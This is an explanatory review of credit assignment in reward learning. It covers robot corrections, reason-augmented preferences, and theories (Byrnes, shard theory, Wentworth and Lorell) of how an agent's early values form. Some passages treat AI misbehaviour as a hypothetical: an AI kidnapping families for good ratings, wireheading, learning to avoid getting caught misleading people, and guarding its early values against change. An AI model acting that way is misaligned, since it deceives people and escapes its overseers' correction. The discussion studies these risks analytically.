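Take k = 7 and λ = 1. A downward push of strength 5, when 4.8 would have been enough, gives a confidence of 7/(2 × 1.96), or about 1.8. A twist of strength 10 that lowers the cup only as much as a push of strength 3 gives 7/(2 × 91), or about 0.04. These values mean little by themselves, so the researchers calibrate them on recorded pushes for which they know what the person was trying to correct. That lets them turn β into c, the probability that the listed features explain the push, and the update becomes

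wᵢ = ŵᵢ + α·c·ΔΦᵢ

With c = 1 this is the all-at-once update, and with c = 0 the robot learns nothing. If both pushes change lowness by 0.4, α is 0.5, and calibration gives c = 0.95 for the first push and 0.05 for the second, the weight on lowness rises by 0.19 after the first, which was about height, and by 0.01 after the second, which wasn't. In practice the researchers calculate β separately for each feature, because people often disturb more than one.

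Twelve people then corrected either the cup's height or its angle, with the relevant feature sometimes missing from the robot's list. When it was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push (p = 0.001), and its weights wandered less. When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated its confidence. But if the cup's angle is missing from the list, that robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright, though it avoids learning something false about height.

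The method can fail when a known feature also explains the correction. In a separate test, twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had a feature only for the laptop on the table, not for people. Some of the paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the correction was about the laptop. Other people took a short route that ignored the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it considered all the paths together. As with length and correctness, the informative examples are those that separate the two features.

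Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) create such examples deliberately in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot replays the same motion while a person moves the objects around it, so the robot's movement can't explain the change. In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to a cup that didn't matter. When the corrections changed only the arm's motion, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the edits moved the laptop instead, one of their models learned roughly the right feature, though others still avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how ordinary users would do.

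A robot can also ask for the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches the feature by guiding the robot's arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from above a laptop to well away from it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks when its confidence is low.

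### Letting a sentence direct the credit

The person could also say what the correction was about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which applies this idea to choices between two attempts at a task. Each choice comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector m, which we can scale to length 1. A second network, which does learn, turns each attempt into a vector h, and the attempt's reward is h·t. ReCouPLe splits h into a part along the reason and a remainder:

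h = (m·h)·m + h′

This is the projection that Fein and colleagues used to delete length from a reward model's internal state, except that ReCouPLe keeps the part that they threw away. The reward splits in the same way, into a part r_m that comes from the reason and a part r′ that comes from everything else. Training then applies the usual preference loss to r_m alone. If d is the chosen attempt's r_m minus the rejected attempt's, the credit to the chosen attempt's vector is proportional to

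(1 − σ(d))·(m·t)·m

The shared error still sets the size of the update, but the sentence sets its direction. An added penalty, (r′_A − r′_B)², pushes the remainder to score the two attempts equally, so it can't explain the choice. A looser version only requires the reason's part to differ between the attempts by more than the remainder does.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers swapped the colours at test time, so a model that had learned colour would reward handling the wrong cube. The table shows how often each model scored the right attempt higher after training on both tasks.

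| Training method | Picking, colours as in training | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours as in training | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 95.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 94.0% | 62.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 96.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 80.7% |

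Adding the reasons as an extra target barely helped, because it gives credit to size without taking any from colour. Removing the strict version's penalty on the remainder lowered its average accuracy with swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%.

The strict version still scored 78.3% on picking when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. But it did worse than training on choices only on pulling with swapped colours, scoring 86.0% against 90.7% after training on four tasks. The gains were larger when the models saw camera images, with picking rising from 16.7% to 70.7% after training on two tasks. In a separate set of tasks, accuracy on a task that none of the models had trained on rose from 54.7% to 66.3%.

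The mathematics doesn't force the network to represent size rather than colour along the direction for "larger". If the larger cube were red in every task, redness would fit just as well. But the same sentence is given as the reason for choices in tasks where the larger cube is red and in tasks where it is blue, so size is the simpler feature to represent there. Part of ReCouPLe's success therefore probably comes from training data in which size and colour already conflict across tasks that share a sentence.

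### What each method takes for granted

One-at-a-time learning assumes that the feature a push changed most is the one the person meant to correct. If that assumption is wrong, the person can see the mistake and push again, because the robot acts on its new weights immediately. A rater choosing between two answers can't correct mistakes this way, since the policy trained on that choice may not exist for months.

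A robot can also try to make the assumption true. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features a person's demonstrations left unclear, then asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in those features and to focus on them. It starts by assuming nothing about the weights of the unclear features, keeps what it learned about the clear ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few, and in a user study both the starting weights and the instructions helped. But if the person ignores the instruction and chooses by something else, the robot still interprets the answer as being about the features it asked about.

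Confidence-weighted learning works only if the feature list is nearly complete or the missing features don't resemble the listed ones. Lengthening the list doesn't remove the problem. Bobu and colleagues warn that with a richer set of possible objectives, some wrong objective will nearly always explain a single correction, so the robot will mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) learns a reward without predefined features, which avoids leaving any out but gives up the warning that comes when the listed features can't explain a correction. A language reward model is in much the same position, since it can fit almost any choice with some combination of features and would rarely fail to explain one.

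ReCouPLe assumes that the stated reasons are true. In these experiments they were true by design, because the researchers generated them, either as a fixed sentence about size or by sampling from the components of the known reward that favoured the chosen attempt. People's reasons are less reliable. In the study of raters' priorities by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, so a rater could sincerely write "this one is more accurate" about an answer that was only longer. ReCouPLe would then train the network to score the longer answer higher along the direction for accuracy. Because training can also change what the network represents along that direction, the network could come to represent length as accuracy. This would be harder to find than an ordinary length bias, because an audit would appear to show the model rewarding accuracy, as the rater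 asked. Testing it on pairs of equally accurate answers of different lengths would still expose the problem.

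## Do an agent's first values block later ones?

A robot that learns from people's pushes estimates what somebody else wants, while an agent that learns from its own rewards comes to want things itself. Those rewards are as ambiguous as the pushes, because several things the agent could come to want are usually present when a reward arrives. If the first of them to earn credit blocked the others from earning any, the order of the agent's early experiences would decide much of what it ends up valuing. The theories about this rest more on everyday examples and argument than on experiments.

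### Credit goes to the active thought

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, has a detailed account that covers humans and hypothetical AI systems with brain-like learning algorithms. He last revised it in January 2026. In his account, one part of the brain learns a model of the world, built from concepts such as "cake" and "taxes". Another part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate reactions to things like sweetness and pain but can't recognise a tax bill. Predictors connect the two by learning to forecast the innate reactions from whatever the person is thinking. When someone bites into a cake, the concept of eating cake is active as the sweetness arrives, so that concept gets the credit and the thought of cake becomes appealing.

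Byrnes's rule is roughly that whatever thought is active when the reaction arrives gets the credit. Gradient descent on a prediction error does the same. So an agent can't want something it has no concept of, and credit can go to the wrong thing. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize might come to feel better about hard work, or about their lucky underwear.

The brain's wiring limits which features a predictor can credit. A predictor connected only to visual areas could credit only sights. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea receives signals about taste and not about sound.

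Credit assignment also depends on timing. Suppose someone is thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. Byrnes thinks attention mostly jumps to the punch before the brain assigns credit, since otherwise thinking about the programme would make the person dread back pain. The brain assigns credit for nausea over a longer delay, because bad food takes hours to cause it. Neurons that respond to taste stay chemically marked for several hours after they fire, and the marked neurons get the credit.

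Once a concept accurately predicts a reward, the prediction error disappears, so other concepts gain no credit. The first good predictor therefore keeps its place when an equally good one comes along, although a better one can still displace it. Byrnes calls this property "Finders Keepers" and thinks it is related to blocking. The arithmetic is the same as for rats that already fear the noise when the light is added. Many experiments have failed to find blocking, so it is uncertain how strongly this happens in brains.

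### Why a perfect match would be dangerous

Byrnes thinks it would be dangerous for an agent to keep learning until its values match its reward exactly, because designers never write a reward that captures exactly what they meant. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines an AI that is rewarded partly through human feedback and kidnaps people's families to get good ratings. The extreme case is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The better the agent's values predict the reward, the more attractive such plans look to it. Some learning is still necessary, because the predictors start out random.

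An agent whose values don't perfectly match its reward can know that a plan would bring a huge reward and not care. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows that it would give him intense feelings but has no desire to try it, because his predictors learn from experience and hardly at all from reading. He also avoids cigarettes so that his desires won't change. An AI could protect its early values in the same way, by avoiding situations that would change them, which could be good or bad depending on the values.

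Halting the process would make the agent's values depend on what it happened to learn early, which could vary with its training environment or even the random seed. Byrnes considers this the lesser problem. He worries more that the agent's early values will be attached to fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing", which don't settle what to do in situations unlike any it has encountered. People settle such cases partly by checking how they feel about them. An AI without human social instincts couldn't do that, and it might extend the concept in ways we would find absurd.

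Designers can't simply stop the learning early either, because a bad value may come first. Byrnes compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". He expects an AI to learn not to get caught before it learns not to mislead, because getting caught immediately annoys people. As long as people catch every deception, the two concepts predict the reward equally well, so under Finders Keepers whichever came first stays. Once some deceptions succeed, "don't get caught" predicts the reward better, and it would displace "don't be misleading" even if that had come first.

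Byrnes thinks people avoid this by updating selectively. He hypothesizes that the brain learns what to feel compassion for from people who are physically present, then applies what it learned, without updating it, when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't learn to cheat absent friends, even though cheating would often benefit them.

Phobias may arise in a similar way. A predictor of fear can trigger the fear it predicts. The thought of spiders causes fright, which matches the prediction and leaves no error to correct it, so the phobia may persist even after thousands of encounters with harmless spiders. This effect is stronger than blocking because the early prediction causes the fear that confirms it.

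### Reward as reinforcement

In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone whose reward centre responds to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

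Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a similar example, in which someone goes for pizza with friends. They think that the evening will be fun, that the shop is nearby and, once a slice is close to their mouth, that it is ready to bite. The taste triggers a reward, and many of these thoughts become more likely in similar situations. The person isn't aiming at reward, and they come to care about it only if thoughts about reward helped lead them to the pizza. Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO. He also withdrew the claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and now says that it makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

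David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) argues that early proxies accumulate instead of blocking one another. A baby's innate reward system can't identify which computations got the lollipop into the baby's mouth, so Udell suggests that it might strengthen everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. Random twitches don't last under this rule because they don't reliably lead to more reward, but any proxy that adds some reward of its own keeps some influence. Udell concludes that it isn't hard to get an agent to acquire a particular value, along with many others.

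On this account, early values affect later ones because they influence which rewards the agent goes on to receive. Udell describes someone who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a top law school for fear of feeding it. Similarly, most people who know that heroin is intensely rewarding refuse it because they can see that craving it would crowd out everything else they care about.

An existing value can outweigh a reward even after the agent has received it. The online commenter peligrietzer, in *peligrietzer's shortform*, gives the example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The reward directly reinforces the decision to take the drug, but the person also learns that the drug has consequences that conflict with a strong existing value, and ends up less inclined to take it again. A single reward changes a habit only a little, so the older value can still affect behavior before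 the habit becomes strong.

Turner has also described something closer to literal blocking. In an imagined training run, an AI earns reward for approaching diamonds. Once the concept of a diamond guides it successfully, little gradient is left to strengthen later, stranger concepts. A critic answered that people sometimes label the wrong object as a diamond, so a concept of what people will label as a diamond would predict the reward better, and training would strengthen it more. Byrnes's exception for better predictors gives the same result.

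Turner used to think that a desire for reward itself would develop late, after the agent already cared about other things. He now considers it more likely that thoughts about reward could receive credit early, because language models learn what a reward is from their pretraining text, before any reinforcement learning begins.

### Reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people have beliefs about their own values, and that reward is evidence about those values in the way that wet ground is evidence of rain. They take literally common remarks like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh."

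Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys the taste, and concludes that escamoles are good. Then they hear that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their estimate of how good the dish is. Next they hear that it is very healthy. This produces no feeling, but they already believe that health is valuable, so they raise the estimate again. Finally, they realize that their built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouth would have caused the disgust whatever their values were. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, so they partly reverse the reduction it caused.

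This is explaining away, with real dislike as the rain and the aversion as the sprinkler. With the same numbers, learning of the aversion lowers the probability of real dislike from 0.56 back to 0.2. If the aversion causes disgust only half the time, the probability falls only to 0.33. The disgust may remain, but it is weaker evidence of real dislike.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view by asking what reward corresponds to in people. If reward is only the innate signal from things like food and sex, then science and love are just means of getting more of that signal, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals acquired in life, we have to explain how anyone acquires a first goal, since learning one seems to require already having a goal to aim at.

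De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles. Innate signals teach by providing evidence about "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares this with sight, where signals from the retina give us information about distance but aren't distance itself. The signal from pressing the button is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a rational agent discounts it once it knows the source. New information can also change an estimate directly. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, before taking a bite.

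### When two explanations fit equally well

The three approaches give different results when a proxy and the intended goal predict a reward equally well. Suppose a girl shares her toys with her brother. Every time, her brother cheers up, her father praises her, and she gets a reward of 1. The father hopes she will come to care about her brother's happiness, and his praise is the proxy. She notices the praise from the start but learns to read her brother's mood only after she has shared ten times.

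The table uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule for Byrnes's account, with the same learning rate as in the rat example (0.2). For shard theory, it uses the policy update with a learning rate of 1. The girl's two thoughts, "Dad will be pleased" and "he'll be happy", both raise her odds of sharing, and not sharing earns no reward. For Wentworth and Lorell's account, the table uses the rain calculation, with a prior probability of 0.2 for each value. The rows use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

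| Account | Brother's happiness noticed from the start | Noticed after ten rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (Byrnes) | Final weight 0.50 | Final weight 0.05 |
| Reinforcement (shard theory) | Gains 0.25 on the first update, if she shares half the time | Gains 0.02 on its first update, if praise already makes her share 98% of the time |
| Inference (Wentworth and Lorell) | Probability 0.56 | Probability 0.56 |

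On Byrnes's account, praise ends up with a weight of about 0.95, so the girl's brother matters to her mainly as a source of praise. Shard theory gives a similar result if praise has already made sharing nearly certain. If praise has raised her chance of sharing only to 70%, her concern for her brother gains 0.21 on its first update, almost as much as if she had noticed him from the beginning. Udell's claim that proxies accumulate therefore fits an agent that still often fails to get the reward, but not a practised one.

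Order makes no difference under inference, but only if she remembers that her brother also cheered up on those first ten occasions. Praise is her only explanation until she thinks of his happiness as a possible cause. She then has to divide the old evidence between the two, and the probability that she values praise falls from 1 to 0.56. De Font-Reaulx's proposal allows either result. His agent can update by Bayes' rule, as in the last row, or by an ordinary error-driven rule that treats the signal as noisy evidence. Under the error-driven rule, the early value has the same advantage as on Byrnes's account.

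None of these rules can determine from such occasions which of the two she values. Sharing while her father is away would help. If she still gets the full reward, inference immediately implies that she values her brother's happiness, and the probability that she values praise drops back to 0.2. Under the prediction-error rule, the error is 0.95, so the weight on her brother's happiness rises by about 0.19 in one step, while the weight on praise doesn't change. But a girl who shares for praise has little reason to share in secret. Her first value may therefore survive because it keeps her from the experiences that would correct it, whichever account of learning is right.

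### Can reflection move the credit?

Suppose a girl who cares about praise grows up and decides she would rather care about her brother. Byrnes thinks nobody has direct control over credit assignment, just as few people can cry at will. But people can make themselves cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, and he suspects thinking the right thoughts at the right moment can shift credit too. An AI might instead edit its own predictors directly.

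Turner has tried something like this. When a compliment feels good, he focuses on the careful work that earned it, hoping the reward will strengthen that work rather than his wish for approval. He calls this a hunch. Under Byrnes's rule, it could work for an unexpected compliment, but a fully expected one would leave little prediction error to redirect.

Udell treats reflection as bargaining, in which a person's strong values look for a common policy that gives each of them what it wants in the situations where that value applies. This resembles testing moral theories against intuitions. Bargaining can change what the girl does without changing which thought earned the reward. People get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no new punishment. Udell admits that shard theory doesn't explain how this happens if credit depends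 on a crude innate system that can't follow such reasoning.

Inference handles reflection most easily. The girl can reason that nearly all children have a built-in liking for praise, which would have made sharing feel good anyway, so the feeling was poor evidence of what she cares about. But the same reasoning weakens the evidence that she values her brother's happiness, because the liking for praise also explains the rewards she might have attributed to it. Reflection would lower her confidence in both values until she found an occasion that separated them. It also depends on how accurate her beliefs are about which reactions are built in.

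### Are values discovered or made?

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post objected that people don't discover their values this way. The reader argued that someone disappointed by a new thing has learned about the thing, and that abandoning a teenage ideal is a change in a person's values rather than a discovery of what they always were. If so, the girl's early rewards create her values rather than mislead her about them, and by the tenth time she values praise.

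Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, answers by comparing values to a fictional character. Harry Potter exists only in books and films, but we can still learn things about him because those words and pictures fit together as depictions of one boy. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly summarises their rewards. Whether such a set exists is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that the sceptic is right if it doesn't.

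The test also separates changes in values from changes in beliefs about values. Ageing and pregnancy alter the rewards themselves for a long time, so the best summary is that the person's values changed. Someone who wants power and then finds they are squeamish about stepping on others may realise they would have been squeamish all along, in which case only their beliefs changed. But the test can't settle the girl's case if "she values praise" and "she values her brother's happiness" summarise her rewards equally well. Wentworth has accepted in discussion that some uncertainty of this kind can remain however much data there is. Two people with similar rewards might then reach different conclusions because they started from different assumptions.

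Byrnes objects to how Wentworth and Lorell handle misleading rewards. They say that a person who feels a drug rush concludes that the drug is interfering with their rewards, as we would blame the television if half the screen turned blue. Byrnes points out that some people just say they love the drug. He attributes the difference to whether the person likes the idea of themselves pursuing it, which learning also shapes. Wentworth and Lorell say this mostly fits their theory, because a person's model of the world includes a model of themselves, so "the drug" and "me taking the drug" can bring different rewards and have different values. That seems fair, but it implies that people can't always identify a misleading reward without relying on values they already have.

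Another reader gave the example of rats that dislike a salty taste until they are short of salt, and then like it. It seems odd to say that their values changed, since they could have valued a healthy salt balance throughout. The reply is that their values are given by the more compact summary of their reactions, so if a constant concern for balance explains both reactions, that is what the rats valued.

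De Font-Reaulx considers the related worry that basic value must be a real property in the world. He responds with an imaginary man, Kurt, who pursues holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy.

A reader raised a harder case for all of them by imagining growing up among children with a puritan work ethic and learning to feel good about dutiful work. With different parents, the same child might have learned to love solving puzzles. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, both children could have real values, since each one's rewards might fit a consistent pattern, and their surroundings would have determined what those values were. De Font-Reaulx holds that the target never changes, so the two children could be estimating the same thing from different evidence. They would then agree only if the dutiful child eventually tried puzzles and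 the other tried dutiful work, but their early values give them little reason to do so.
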